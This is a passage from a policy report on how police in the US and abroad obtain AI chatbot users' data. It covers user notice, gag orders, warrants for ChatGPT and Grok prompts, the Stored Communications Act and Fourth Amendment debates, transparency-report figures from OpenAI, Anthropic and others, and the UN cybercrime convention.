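In 2024, OpenAI's policy was that it "may" tell users before giving their data to a government. Under the 2026 version, OpenAI "provides notice to the user before disclosing the information" unless the law forbids it or the circumstances are exceptional. Google, Microsoft, Meta and Anthropic make similar promises, though Anthropic's policy does not specify that notice will come before disclosure.

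The user may be the only person who can tell that a request is wrong. He knows that he is a journalist, or that someone else was using the account that month, and he has a reason to hire a lawyer. *A List of ICE Subpoenas to Tech Companies* (Trujillo, 2026) found that demands from ICE, the US immigration enforcement agency, typically become public only when a user gets notice and goes to court, or when a company reports them. A user in Jakarta will find it harder to object when Indonesian police ask a company in California for his name. He may not know which country's court to go to, and none of these five companies promises a minimum number of days between notice and disclosure.

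Notifying a user can ruin a fraud investigation. A scammer who learns that police want his account records can warn his accomplices, abandon his other accounts and move the money. If police have already had OpenAI preserve his chats, he can't destroy the company's copy, but he can still move the money. The preservation request may itself alert him, since OpenAI reserves the right to tell users about such requests "when circumstances warrant".

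The company may also alert a suspect by enforcing its own rules. Meta warns police that if a request draws its attention to ongoing misconduct, Meta will act to stop it, which may reveal to the user that the company knows about it. Closing an account could protect potential victims but also ruin the investigation.

#### Gag orders and late notice

American investigators can deal with this problem by asking a judge for a gag order, also called a secrecy or non-disclosure order. The SCA allows one if notice would, for example, lead a suspect to flee or destroy evidence. Microsoft received gag orders with 32% of its American demands in the second half of 2025, 1,823 in all. If the detective in Manila uses mutual legal assistance, the American prosecutor who handles her request can seek a gag order along with the warrant.

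A Philippine detective who sends a direct request has less protection against the company telling the user about it. OpenAI makes an exception when notice is "prohibited by law", but does not specify whose law. A Philippine secrecy order might persuade the company, though an American court would not necessarily enforce it. OpenAI may also withhold notice that would be "counterproductive", but its example is a hijacked account, not a suspect who might flee. A careful detective would ask the company about notice before sending the order. Meta is clearer and tells police who fear the effect of notice to get a court order or other legal process that prohibits it.

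Under the EU's e-Evidence Regulation, the authority that issues an order for data is responsible for informing the person whose data it requests, and it can delay doing so to protect the investigation.

Gag orders are not always necessary. Microsoft once challenged a national security letter, an FBI demand for subscriber information that needs no judge's approval, because it barred the company from telling a business customer about the demand. The government withdrew the letter and got the data from the customer, which Microsoft says did not compromise the investigation. The argument against gag orders is much weaker when the customer is a scammer, who cannot be trusted to hand over the evidence.

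When a gag order expires, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Meta promise to tell the user, with some exceptions. By then the user can no longer prevent the disclosure, but may still be able to complain or challenge the evidence at trial. In an emergency, a company may withhold notice by choice, so there may be no gag order to expire. Google promises to notify the user if it learns that the emergency has passed, and Meta has a similar rule. OpenAI promises late notice only where the law had forbidden it to tell the user, so someone whose data it gave to an impostor who faked an emergency might never find out.

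## 2025 and 2026: warrants for chat logs and the dispute over which US law covers them

American police can force OpenAI to hand over chats if they have a warrant, but no federal example was public until October 2025. That month, *First known ChatGPT data warrant sparks civil society calls* (Brewster, 2025) reported on one that a court in Maine had just unsealed. Agents from Homeland Security Investigations had struggled for a year to identify the administrator of several dark web sites that hosted child sexual abuse material. They got a new lead when he told an undercover agent how he used ChatGPT.

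### The Maine warrant

The administrator gave the agent some of his prompts, along with all or part of ChatGPT's answers. The prompts were unrelated to the crime. In one, he asked what would happen if Sherlock Holmes met Q from Star Trek, according to Cybersecurity News' *DHS Asks OpenAI To Share Information on ChatGPT Prompts Used By Users*. In another, he asked for a poem in the style of Donald Trump.

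The agents didn't know the name on the account, so the warrant ordered OpenAI to identify whoever had entered the prompts and hand over that person's other conversations, names and addresses linked to the account, and any payment data. OpenAI sent back an Excel spreadsheet, according to a blog post by Stanford policy fellow Riana Pfefferkorn (Pfefferkorn 2025, *Eight (or so) Questions to Ask about the ChatGPT Warrant*). Its contents are not public. The government has arrested a suspect, but it is unclear how much OpenAI's data helped.

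### Grok prompts and an investment fraud case

The FBI already had a suspect, Simon Tuck, when it obtained a warrant for Grok prompts in January 2026. It accuses him of harassing a woman's husband with threats, false reports to the husband's employer, and hoax calls that sent armed police to the couple's home. Agents searched Tuck's home, and he admitted in an interview that he used AI. They found signs of Grok in his Chromebook's browser history and then sought the prompts from xAI, which makes Grok, according to lecture slides by Pfefferkorn (2026), *Intro to the U.S. Legal System, Privacy, Surveillance & Law Enforcement*.

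The company returned prompts that had produced about 200 pornographic videos of a woman who closely resembled the wife, according to Court Watch's *FBI Got Grok to Hand Over Prompts Used to Create Nonconsensual Porn*. The FBI says Tuck also used Grok to write a complaint to the husband's employer. Agents had used the laptop's browser history to identify the company that held the prompts.

In June 2026, lawyers for Richard Kim, the former chief executive of Zero Edge, asked a court in New York to cancel a warrant requiring OpenAI to hand over his ChatGPT data. Kim was awaiting trial on charges that he lied to investors about how he would use their money and then misappropriated it. His lawyers said the warrant was too broad, covered the wrong dates and would reveal his communications with them. The judge ordered OpenAI not to respond until she had ruled, according to Lee (2026), in *Former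 Goldman Sachs Casino Fraudster Moves to Quash OpenAI Subpoena Citing Privilege*. The court does not appear to have published a decision on the motion.

Kim's objection was about legal privilege, which the court in *Heppner* had refused to extend to a defendant's chats with Claude. Roth and Wexler argue in *AI Privilege and the Legal Services Crisis* that the court was wrong to reject the claim so broadly. American law already protects some conversations with interpreters and accountants if a client needs them to get legal help, and Roth and Wexler would apply the same test to chatbots. In a private lawsuit that June, a New York state judge was more receptive than the *Heppner* court and cancelled a subpoena to OpenAI because the chats were protected preparation for litigation, according to The Law Reporters' *Judge Blocks Bid to Access ChatGPT Records* (2026). Foreign police who obtain an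 American warrant through mutual legal assistance could face similar objections if the suspect learns about the warrant in time.

### Does the Stored Communications Act cover a chatbot?

None of these cases settled whether the Stored Communications Act (SCA) covers chatbots. The Act applies to two kinds of service, and Colorado Lawyer's *From Prompt to Production* (2026) sets out both definitions. An "electronic communication service" gives users "the ability to send or receive wire or electronic communications". A "remote computing service" gives the public "computer storage or processing services" through an electronic communications system.

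In 1986 email was the obvious example of the first kind. The second covered companies that stored files or processed data for customers without a large computer of their own. Congress was thinking of people writing to other people, or businesses sending out their records for processing, not people asking a computer to write something for them.

Stephanie Pell, a former federal prosecutor, and Richard Salgado, formerly of Google, argue in *Installing a Content Patch in the Stored Communications Act* (2026) that the Act covers prompts anyway. They point out that Congress defined "electronic communication" broadly and did not require a second person, so someone who uploads data for their own use is still sending one. They add that Congress knew customers would send data to be stored or processed, and conclude that a prompt sent to an AI service is protected content.

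Pfefferkorn (2026), in *Applying Federal Digital Communications Privacy Law to Hosted AI Models*, adds an argument based on how courts treat websites. For more than 20 years, American courts have treated data passing between a browser and a website as electronic communications, even though there may be only a computer at the other end. They have also treated search queries and information typed into web forms as content. Pfefferkorn thinks a chatbot's answers are content too, because the Act defines content as information about the "substance, purport, or meaning" of a communication.

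Pfefferkorn also finds some support in the Maine case. The agent's affidavit cited the SCA's rules on compelled disclosure, which suggests the government thought they applied to OpenAI. But she admits the agent may just have copied the paragraph from an earlier application for emails. The warrant for the Grok prompts is still sealed, so it offers no evidence on this point.

#### The argument against coverage

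Even if a prompt is an electronic communication, an opponent could argue that OpenAI isn't the kind of provider the SCA regulates. In 2005 a federal court in New York held that the SCA did not cover JetBlue, although customers sent the airline their details through its website. JetBlue used the internet to do business, but it didn't provide a communication service to the public. On this view, a ChatGPT user is writing to OpenAI, much as JetBlue's customers were writing to the airline.

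That comparison works less well for remote computing. JetBlue's customers were buying flights, while OpenAI's customers want a computer to process what they type, which is close to the definition. However, the Act bans remote computing services from disclosing content only if the company is not authorised to access it for purposes other than providing storage or processing. Many AI companies reserve the right to train their models on users' chats. A court could decide that training serves the company's own purposes and that the ban therefore doesn't apply.

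A California appeal court used similar reasoning in July 2024 when it held that Snap and Meta fell outside the Act's bar because they used customers' content for their own business. Pell and Salgado (2024), in *Privacy Protections of the Stored Communications Act Gutted by California Court*, objected that the ruling upset a decades-old understanding of the law. The state's supreme court agreed to review the decision, and federal courts don't have to follow it.

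The training argument would also have strange results. A scammer who switched off training might gain the Act's protection, while a victim who left it on would have none. Courts and police also generally treated Gmail as covered, even though Google scanned messages to choose advertisements until 2017.

Another difficulty is that the Act allows disclosure with the consent of the sender or recipient. If OpenAI is the recipient of a prompt, it could arguably consent itself. A court would have good reason to reject this argument, because it would make the ban on disclosure almost meaningless for chatbots, but the Act's wording doesn't rule it out.

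Pell and Salgado have the better case for ordinary consumer chatbots, mainly because "processing services" describes them well. But the text is not entirely clear, and their own reform proposal includes a new definition of that phrase. At a 2026 conference, a panel of privacy lawyers agreed that the Act probably covers many chatbots under both definitions, but accepted that a court could decide otherwise because of its outdated wording (Perkins Coie, *Old Doctrines, New Terrain*).

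#### The December 2026 ruling

On 3 December 2026 Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley, a federal judge in California, declined to assume that the Stored Communications Act (SCA) covers ChatGPT. Families of people killed or hurt in a school shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, and the provincial government are suing OpenAI. The company wanted the court to keep the shooter's chats secret, partly because of the SCA. Corley ordered their release on 8 December with narrow redactions, according to Faisal (2026, *Judge Orders OpenAI to Release Tumbler Ridge Shooter's ChatGPT Logs*). She wrote that OpenAI had not shown that the Act "applies to ChatGPT", as quoted in a post by the Canadian lawyer Kyla Lee (2026, *Your ChatGPT Conversations Are Not Private*).

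This decision is weaker than a ruling that the Act doesn't apply. The judge found that OpenAI had failed to give the compelling reasons required for secrecy. Many of the messages had already appeared in the press, which made it harder to justify sealing everything. Another company, or OpenAI with a fuller argument, might persuade a different judge. Still, OpenAI had a strong incentive to argue its case well and lost, so foreign police now have a decision they can quote when a company says the SCA forbids disclosure.

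### What each answer means for foreign police

Suppose police in British Columbia are investigating an extortionist who used ChatGPT to write his threats. A Canadian judge can issue a production order if there are reasonable grounds to believe that someone committed an offence and that the data will be evidence of it. If the SCA covers ChatGPT, OpenAI's American company cannot hand over the chats in response to that order. Because Canada has no CLOUD Act agreement with the United States, the police would have to use mutual legal assistance and show probable cause to an American judge.

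If the Act does not cover ChatGPT, OpenAI could send the chats to Canada the same day. It could also refuse, because the Canadian order would still have no force in the United States. Its decision would depend on its own policy, its promises to users and any other privacy law that applies, such as European data protection law for users in Europe. If it refused, police would still need mutual legal assistance.

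Foreign police would gain most in emergencies. OpenAI could send a kidnapper's chats directly to police in Manila, without going through the FBI. But companies would also be free to comply with requests from governments that jail their critics, and if those governments pressured them, they could no longer reply that American law forbids them to hand over the chats.

If the SCA doesn't cover chatbots, foreign police also could no longer rely on the American duty to preserve data on request, which applies only to services under that law. The Budapest Convention's 24-hour network could still pass on a request to save a scammer's chats, but American officials would need another legal basis to make the company comply. The rule that American warrants reach data stored abroad depends on the same SCA definitions, which Pervaiz traces through the CLOUD Act and the cybercrime treaties. If an AI company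 kept its chats in Dublin, the FBI might then face Microsoft's old argument that an American warrant doesn't reach data stored there.

### Chatrie and the Fourth Amendment

American users may have constitutional protection even if the SCA does not apply. The Fourth Amendment bars unreasonable government searches, and since *Warshak* in 2010 courts and companies have generally accepted that police need a warrant for the contents of emails. The government's main counterargument is the third-party doctrine, under which people lose this protection for information they voluntarily give to a company.

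On 29 June 2026 the Supreme Court limited that doctrine in *Chatrie v. United States*. After a 2019 robbery at a Virginia credit union, police used a geofence warrant, a warrant for data on every phone in an area at a given time. Google gave them data on phones within 150 metres, and police narrowed the results over several rounds to three names. One was Okello Chatrie, whose phone had sent Google his location.

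The Court ruled six to three that police conducted a search when they obtained about two hours of Chatrie's location data. Justice Elena Kagan, writing for the majority, rejected the government's argument that he had chosen to turn on Google's location history, partly because Google did not explain in its requests how much data it would collect. She reasoned that people carry smartphones to use apps, and that they do not give up their constitutional rights by accepting an app's terms.

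The Court did not decide whether the warrant was valid. It left the lower court to decide whether police had probable cause for each step and had described their target precisely enough. Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson would have ruled the search unconstitutional because no judge supervised the narrowing. Justice Samuel Alito, dissenting, thought the decision would make no difference to Chatrie, since courts can admit evidence that police gathered in good faith under a defective warrant. NC Criminal Law's *Supreme Court Rules that a Geofence Warrant Is a Search* (2026) also says he will probably gain nothing, but predicts that the ruling will affect other searches of large databases.

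*Chatrie* makes it harder to argue that people give up their privacy by typing to a chatbot, but the case concerned location data. Best Lawyers considers *Warshak* the closer precedent for chats, because a prompt, like an email, is something a person wrote and entrusted to a provider. Chats may well be more revealing than two hours of someone's movements. Justice Neil Gorsuch, who voted with the majority for different reasons, compared Chatrie's location data to an electronic diary, a description that fits many people's chat histories better.

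The lawyers on the 2026 panel warned that a court might consider a conversation less private if it passes through several AI agents or plug-ins from other companies, because more companies can read it.

#### Foreign suspects

*Chatrie* may not protect a scammer in Cambodia. In 1990 the Supreme Court held that the Fourth Amendment did not protect a Mexican citizen's homes in Mexico from a search by American agents, largely because he had no substantial ties to the United States. The courts have not settled how far that ruling applies to data on a server in California.

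The SCA protects foreigners more clearly than the Constitution does. In 2011 a federal appeals court refused to make Microsoft hand over an Indian citizen's Hotmail messages for a civil fraud case in Australia, holding that the SCA protects foreigners' messages stored in the United States. If the SCA does not cover chatbots, foreign users could lose that protection and have no constitutional protection in its place.

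The Fourth Amendment also restrains only the American government and those acting for it, so *Chatrie* would not bar OpenAI from sending chats to Indonesian police on its own initiative.

### Reverse prompt searches

The Maine warrant was a reverse prompt search, because the agents had the text and wanted to know who had entered it. But OpenAI was very unlikely to pick out an innocent person, because the warrant identified the prompts, answers and dates, and the affidavit devoted five pages to ChatGPT's long responses. The agents also had good reason to think that the person who entered the prompts ran the abuse sites, because he had told them so.

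Many people might ask about Sherlock Holmes and Star Trek, and a short prompt may match thousands of conversations. The answers were especially useful because a chatbot usually words its answer differently each time, so a long, exact answer can point to one conversation.

Searches can easily be much broader. Pfefferkorn gives the example of a warrant for everyone who searched for an address before an arson there, which might identify the arsonist but also party guests, a taxi driver and someone delivering pizza. In 2023 the Justice Department demanded the identities of hundreds of people who had searched for the two main parties' headquarters in Washington before someone planted pipe bombs there in January 2021. Google had complied with earlier warrants in the investigation but fought this one in secret, calling it "grossly overbroad", according to Bloomberg Law's *Google’s Secret Warrant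 Fight Over DOJ Pipe Bomb Probe Revealed* (2026).

A similar problem arises in online fraud cases. Suppose the detective in Manila has a long message from a romance scammer and suspects that ChatGPT wrote it. She asks OpenAI to find every account containing that text. The search might find the scammer, but it could also find a victim who pasted the message into ChatGPT to ask whether it was genuine, or a bank employee translating it for a fraud report. Several scammers may also use the same script. A search limited to ChatGPT's answers would exclude most of the innocent people, but it could miss the scammer if they edited the message before sending it.

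The law professor Paul Ohm argues that the SCA probably does not authorise reverse searches, and that they probably violate the Fourth Amendment. *Chatrie* did not settle either point. A warrant as narrow as Maine's is much more likely to survive a legal challenge than one for everyone who asked how to write a love letter in Indonesian.

#### When the request comes from abroad

A foreign request for only a user's name may still fall under the SCA's bar, even though a name is an account record. If OpenAI identifies the user whose account contains a particular message, it also reveals what he typed or what ChatGPT wrote for him, which arguably discloses content. A cautious company that thinks the Act covers its chatbot would therefore insist on an American warrant, even if police want only the name.

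The detective could seek that warrant through mutual legal assistance. Her request would be stronger if she supplied the whole message, the date, and evidence that the sender had used ChatGPT. Without that evidence, she would be asking an American judge to authorise a search of millions of people's chats based on a guess.

OpenAI could help her before the warrant arrives by searching for the exact text, preserving any matching account and keeping the result to itself. This would stop the chats from disappearing while the request went through Washington. But OpenAI would be searching other people's conversations for a foreign police force before any American judge had approved it. If the text were a joke about a king, even a secret list of matching accounts could endanger the people on it, because a government that learned of the list could demand it.

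OpenAI could also refuse to search without an account name by citing its rule that police must identify an account "unambiguously". Pfefferkorn doubts that a request matching several accounts would meet this rule. The Maine request evidently met it, or OpenAI chose not to enforce it.

AI companies could go further and store chats in a way that makes such searches impossible. Pfefferkorn notes that Google did something similar with location history, moving it from its servers to users' phones after geofence warrants had grown to more than a quarter of all the warrants it received in the United States. This would be harder for a chatbot company that wants to keep users' histories available on every device and check them for abuse. It would also make scammers harder to find, including for the company's own investigators.

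## 2024 to 2026: what the companies' transparency reports show

OpenAI and Anthropic publish half-yearly counts of government requests for user data. Requests are rising fast from a very low base. Neither company says which countries the requests came from, so outsiders can't tell how many foreign fraud investigators have asked for chats or how many received them.

### OpenAI

OpenAI gives separate counts for non-content requests, such as subpoenas, content requests, such as search warrants, and emergency requests.

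OpenAI reported receiving 37 data requests in the first half of 2024, 71 in the second half, and 309 in the second half of 2025. The latest figures on its *Trust & transparency* page add up to 794 for January to June 2026.

| Period | Non-content | Content | Emergency | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January–June 2024 | 29 (18) | 8 (6) | 0 (0) | 37 (24) |
| July–December 2024 | 57 (43) | 13 (10) | 1 (1) | 71 (54) |
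| July–December 2025 | 224 (146) | 75 (62) | 10 (1) | 309 (209) |
| January–June 2026 | 620 | 146 | 28 | 794 |

The total rose more than fourfold in a year, from 71 to 309, though the table is missing the first half of 2025. It then grew by a factor of 2.6 in the next six months, as content requests roughly doubled and non-content and emergency requests nearly tripled.

OpenAI does not explain this increase, and ChatGPT's growing popularity accounts for only part of it. OpenAI had about 800 million weekly users in November 2025 and said in September 2026 that it had 1.2 billion, 50% more. Police may also have learned that the records exist, especially after the Maine warrant became public in October 2025.

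The total is still small, at one request in six months for every 1.5 million weekly users. But a request can cover several accounts. In late 2025 OpenAI disclosed data on 392 accounts in response to 209 requests. The counts also exclude private lawsuits, which OpenAI handles separately, so they don't include the 20 million conversations that a court ordered it to produce for The New York Times.

#### How often OpenAI discloses data

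In late 2025 OpenAI disclosed data in 83% of content requests (62 of 75) and 65% of non-content requests (146 of 224). The rate may be higher for content, the more sensitive data, because a judge has already found probable cause before a search warrant reaches the company, while a subpoena may have had no such check. Foreign police may also have lowered the non-content rate, because they can ask OpenAI directly for a user's name, and the company can refuse. Without a breakdown by country, it is impossible to tell whether they did.

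A year earlier the two rates were almost equal, at 77% for content and 75% for non-content. That comparison means little because there were only 13 content requests, so one more disclosure would have raised the content rate by eight points.

OpenAI disclosed data in response to one of the ten emergency requests it received in late 2025. It gives no reasons for not disclosing data in the other nine cases. Some of those requests may have come from impostors, or from police whose cases involved no danger to life, or OpenAI may have had no matching account. Ten requests are too few to show whether OpenAI is unusually strict.

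For 2026, the web page gives only the number of requests received. If OpenAI disclosed data at the same rates as in late 2025, it did so for about 530 requests, including about 120 content requests. The true figures could be quite different if the mix of requests has changed.

OpenAI does not say whether it counts a content request as "disclosed" if the police got only the account holder's name. A request without disclosure was not necessarily refused, since the police may have withdrawn it or the company may still have been considering it when the reporting period ended.

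### Anthropic

Anthropic received one request in the second half of 2024, for non-content data, and disclosed nothing. Anthropic then reported none at all for the first half of 2025. In the second half, Anthropic received 22:

| Type of request, July–December 2025 | Requests | Accounts | Requests where it gave data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content | 2 | 8 | 2 |
| Non-content | 20 | 55 | 7 |
| Emergency | 0 | 0 | 0 |
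| Preservation | 7 | 29 | Does not apply |

Anthropic gave data in 35% of non-content requests, compared with 65% for OpenAI. Anthropic may be stricter, but its practice of referring police to its business customers might also explain some of the difference. If police asked Anthropic about an employee's account and then got the records from the employer, Anthropic might still count that as a request in which it gave no data.

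The account figures are not comparable either, because Anthropic counts the accounts that police asked about, while OpenAI counts only the accounts whose data it disclosed.

Anthropic's count of preservation requests is useful because OpenAI publishes no equivalent. Police asked Anthropic to preserve data from 29 accounts but requested content from only eight. Some police forces may have returned with warrants in 2026, and others may have given up or still be waiting for a treaty request to reach an American judge.

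Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026), a web page last updated on 23 July, did not include 2026 figures on government requests. By then the company had published its count of banned accounts for January to June, so the request figures seem to take longer to publish.

### Google, Microsoft, Meta and SpaceXSI

Older internet companies receive far more police requests than OpenAI does. Microsoft receives about 50,000 law enforcement demands a year, affecting roughly 110,000 accounts. Meta received 374,516 government requests in the first half of 2025, according to the data visualisation site Voronoi, which used Meta's figures. That is about 470 times OpenAI's total for the first half of 2026. About 46,000 (12%) of the requests to Meta were emergency requests, compared with under 4% at OpenAI. Meta supplied data in about 79% of cases.

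Google's *Transparency Report* has downloadable half-yearly figures going back to 2009. Google, Microsoft and Meta all break their figures down by country, but none of them appears to count requests for chatbot data separately. If Indian police ask Google for a suspect's Gemini chats, the request goes into the same total for India as requests for Gmail messages. OpenAI's figures are all about its own services, but it doesn't break them down by country.

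Microsoft could report requests for each product separately. It already counts requests about business customers separately, and received 166 in the first half of 2024. A separate count for its chatbot, Copilot, would be harder if police ask for everything in an account, because one request could cover emails, files and chats. Microsoft could count such a request under each product if it warned readers not to add the figures together.

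SpaceXSI does not appear to publish any count of requests for Grok data, although the FBI has obtained Grok prompts with a warrant.

### Foreign requests that look American

Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic reports the type of crime being investigated or the reasons for refusing a request. The number of foreign requests OpenAI received about fraud in the first half of 2026 could therefore be anything from zero to several hundred.

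A breakdown by country would help, but it would miss many foreign cases. When the detective in Manila seeks a scammer's chats by treaty, American officials serve OpenAI with a warrant from an American judge. OpenAI would probably count this as an American content request and might not know that the investigation was Philippine. Similarly, a treaty request sent through Dublin reaches OpenAI's Irish company as Irish legal process. The companies that supplied data for the French investigation of Mohamed Amra may have counted every request as American.

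Tables that count requests by country are least reliable for chats, which police in most countries may be able to get only through the American government. A table might then show no successful foreign requests for content, even if American judges had granted dozens. The Justice Department could correct this by publishing how many foreign requests it sends to AI companies and for which countries.

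OpenAI doesn't say whether it has received any British orders under the CLOUD Act agreement. British law often keeps such orders secret, so it is also unclear whether OpenAI's totals would include them.

Other foreign requests may not appear at all. OpenAI defines both content and non-content requests as "legal process", so if a foreign police officer writes a letter asking for a user's name without a court order, OpenAI may refuse the request and not count it. The count also wouldn't include requests that police decided not to make because they expected to fail.

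#### One request, many people's chats

The number of accounts can also be a poor guide to how intrusive a request was. The Maine warrant might appear in OpenAI's table as one content request and one account, although the company may have had to search many other people's conversations to find that account. Stanford's Center for Internet and Society (Stanford CIS 2025) asked what OpenAI can do when a warrant names no account, how far back it can search and whether this differs between free and paid plans. OpenAI's reports do not include this information. A separate count of reverse prompt searches, with the numbers of accounts searched and disclosed, would give users much more information.

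### National security requests

The totals also exclude American national security requests, such as national security letters and orders under the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, which can cover content. American law lets companies publish only ranges for these requests. For late 2025, OpenAI reported between 0 and 249 requests affecting between 0 and 249 accounts, the same ranges as in early 2024. If the true number was 249, the government's total would be 558 requests instead of 309.

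Anthropic reports a narrower range, but each figure covers a whole year and comes out a year late. The company received between 0 and 99 requests in each of 2023 and 2024.

A company that has never received such a request can say so. Automattic, which runs the blogging services WordPress.com and Tumblr, reported "None" for every half-year from 2020 to June 2025. But if a company later receives its first request, changing "None" to a range would reveal that. A company might use a range from the start to avoid this, so OpenAI's and Anthropic's ranges are not evidence that they have received any.

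These ranges cover only requests from the American government. If a foreign intelligence agency asked OpenAI for a user's name, the request would either go into the ordinary total or not appear.

### Reports under the EU's Digital Services Act

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) requires companies to report, by member state, the official orders they receive. These are orders to act against illegal content, under Article 9, and orders to provide information about users, under Article 10.

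OpenAI's figure for 2025 was zero. Its *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter* covers ChatGPT, its search function, customised versions called GPTs, a developer forum and the first version of the video generator Sora, but not the API.

It would be surprising if no police force in the EU had asked OpenAI for user data all year, since ChatGPT's search function alone averaged about 159.1 million monthly users there in the six months to March 2026, according to Search Engine Journal. More likely, OpenAI counts only binding orders made under Articles 9 or 10 of the DSA and refers readers to its half-yearly reports for other requests. Article 10 sets formal conditions, such as telling the recipient how to challenge the order. If French police relied on French criminal procedure and didn't mention the DSA, OpenAI may have counted their order only in its half-yearly totals,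 which wouldn't show that it was French.

Companies evidently differ on which government requests they report under the DSA. Automattic lists 11 DSA requests for information about WordPress.com users, from seven EU countries. Its table of all government requests for WordPress.com has the same 11 requests from the same seven countries, so it seems to treat every request from an EU government as reportable. If OpenAI did the same, its figure might be well above zero.

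A company may not have enough information to decide whether an order is covered. Free, a French internet provider, says in its DSA report that the authorities' systems do not always let it determine this. Google's report for the first half of 2025 counts Article 9 and 10 orders only for the company's largest services, and Google publishes other requests separately. Anthropic's report, for May to December 2025, covers only some aspects of Claude.ai.

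National regulators also have to publish figures. The Irish media regulator, Coimisiún na Meán (2025), must report each year on the orders that Irish authorities issue. But an order from a French judge to OpenAI's Irish company would belong in the French regulator's report. Counting the orders sent to companies in Dublin would require checking every member state's reports, and would work only if those reports named the recipients.

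The Law Society of Ireland's *ChatGPT faces extra obligations under DSA* (2026) reports that the European Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine on 31 August 2026. OpenAI has four months to meet the extra obligations, which include independent audits and publishing its DSA figures every six months instead of every year. More frequent reports may not improve the figures on police requests if OpenAI keeps the same definition of an order. Anthropic is well below the threshold for designation, which is 45 million monthly users in the EU.

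### What Automattic publishes

One of Automattic's half-yearly reports gives details of 44 government requests for information about WordPress.com users. The company disclosed some or all of the information in 41% of cases, but that overall rate doesn't show whether police in different countries had a similar chance of getting data.

| Country | Requests | Share where it gave data | Accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
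| United States | 20 | 90% | 76 |
| India | 5 | 0% | 4 |
| Brazil | 4 | 0% | 12 |
| Italy | 3 | 0% | 3 |
| Ten other countries | 12 | 0% | 17 |
| Total | 44 | 41% | 112 |

American police got data nine times out of ten, and foreign police got none. Foreign police also got nothing in the first half of 2024, when Automattic received 119 requests about Tumblr users, 111 of them American, and did not give data in response to any of the other eight. OpenAI's 65% disclosure rate for non-content requests could reflect a similar split, or foreign police could be getting data almost as often as American police.

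Automattic also gives the subject of each EU request. One of the 11 concerned phishing and two concerned defamation. It sorts American requests into subpoenas, court orders, warrants and emergencies. It also describes some of the requests it turned down, including one from a Greek law enforcement agency about a news site accused of defaming a senior official, and one from a Malaysian government agency that sought detailed information about the user behind a political commentary site but supplied no valid legal process.

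Automattic says in its *Transparency Report Update* (2024) that it publishes this information because it "belongs to the public". Its tables don't identify treaty requests, so some of the 20 American requests could have begun abroad. "Some or all" information could mean anything from an email address to the whole account.

### Should AI companies publish more?

A table by country would be useful to police. The detective in Manila has to decide whether to get a Philippine warrant and ask OpenAI for a name, or start a treaty request that may take ten months. She would ask directly if she could see that OpenAI had answered eight of the last ten Philippine orders, but could go straight to a treaty request if it had answered none. Governments negotiating CLOUD Act agreements would also have better evidence of how often the existing rules prevent their police from getting chats.

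Users could use the figures to see which governments request their data most often and whether the company ever refuses. The reasons for refusal would also matter, because OpenAI promises to screen foreign orders against human rights norms but publishes nothing showing that it has ever refused one on those grounds.

OpenAI and Anthropic don't explain in their half-yearly reports why they leave out which countries requests came from. The best argument for doing so is that naming a country with very few requests could tip off a suspect. Anthropic received two content requests in late 2025, and if it had named a country, a suspect there might have guessed that police were reading his chats. But Automattic lists countries that made a single request, and a company worried about tipping off suspects could group countries with few requests or wait a year before naming them. The argument is also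 much weaker for OpenAI now that it receives hundreds of requests every six months.

A company might also fear that governments would use the table against it. If a justice minister saw that OpenAI had refused every request from his country, he might threaten to block ChatGPT. He might also send more requests if he saw that it usually complied with those from a neighbouring country. Detailed reasons for refusal could help impostors forge more convincing requests, though broad categories such as "no valid legal process" would reveal little. OpenAI rightly warns in its DSA report that differences between services and legal obligations can make figures hard to compare, but a note explaining those differences would resolve most of this problem.

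Governments are unlikely to provide the missing information themselves. In the summer of 2026 the Oversight Board, which Meta set up and funds to advise on content decisions, made freedom of information requests in five countries about official influence on AI chatbots. Asare-Kyei (2026), a member of the board, reports in *Government Influence on AI Chatbots is a Black Box. That Must Change* that all of them were declined. She wants both governments and companies to disclose more.

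According to Abdalla, the Global Network Initiative is preparing a report on how governments and others use legal processes to get data from generative AI services. Rijo (2026) points out in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* that OpenAI has promised a safety report every six months from early 2027, but has not committed to breaking down even its referrals to police by country. OpenAI counts these referrals separately from police requests for data.

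## 2024 to 2026: the UN cybercrime convention and the human rights objections

The United Nations Convention against Cybercrime would let police seek chat logs with the help of many governments that have not joined the Budapest Convention. The UN General Assembly adopted it in December 2024, but police cannot use it yet because it needs 40 ratifications and has only three. Human rights groups and some technology companies have urged governments not to join, mainly because the treaty would also help governments that prosecute their critics.

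### From St Petersburg to Hanoi

Russia helped prepare the Budapest Convention but was the only Council of Europe member that never signed it, according to *Russia asked the UN for a treaty against ‘extremism’*, an explainer from Meduza, a Russian news outlet based in Latvia. OCCRP's *Critics Say Russia Wants UN Cyber Treaty to Harm Rights, Protect Criminals* reports that in 2014 a Russian official and a Russian academic argued that the convention violated state sovereignty by permitting cross-border investigations.

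Russia presented its own draft in July 2016, at a St Petersburg forum for the heads of security and intelligence agencies. In December 2019 the General Assembly agreed to start negotiating a treaty. The vote was 79 to 60, according to Schjolberg's *Proposal for a UN Convention on Cybercrime*, so fewer than half of the UN's 193 members were in favour.

Russia wanted the treaty to cover much more than hacking and fraud. Its draft described extremism partly as "humiliation by means of ICTs" (information and communications technologies). EU Cyber Direct's *Russia’s vision for a cybercrime treaty* warned that such a vague term would encourage political repression. China wanted to criminalize the "dissemination of false information", according to The Record's *China proposes UN treaty criminalizes ‘dissemination of false information’*.

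Neither proposal was adopted, but governments that mainly wanted evidence did well. The sharing of electronic evidence, which appears in the treaty's full title, drove the negotiations, according to *The final call* (Walker and Oliveira, 2024).

At the last negotiating session, in August 2024, Russia (2024) complained that the text still left out terrorism, extremism, and trafficking in drugs and weapons. Russia wanted a separate protocol on these crimes if other states would not add them. According to Sizzltek wiki's *United Nations Convention against Cybercrime*, a copy of the Wikipedia article, Russia, India and 21 other states also supported an unsuccessful attempt to delete a clause on human rights and fundamental freedoms.

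The treaty opened for signature in Hanoi on 25 October 2025. Human Rights Watch criticised the choice of host, saying that Vietnam typically uses its laws to silence online criticism of its leaders (Dawn's *More than 60 UN members sign cybercrime treaty opposed by rights groups*).

#### 96 signatures and three ratifications

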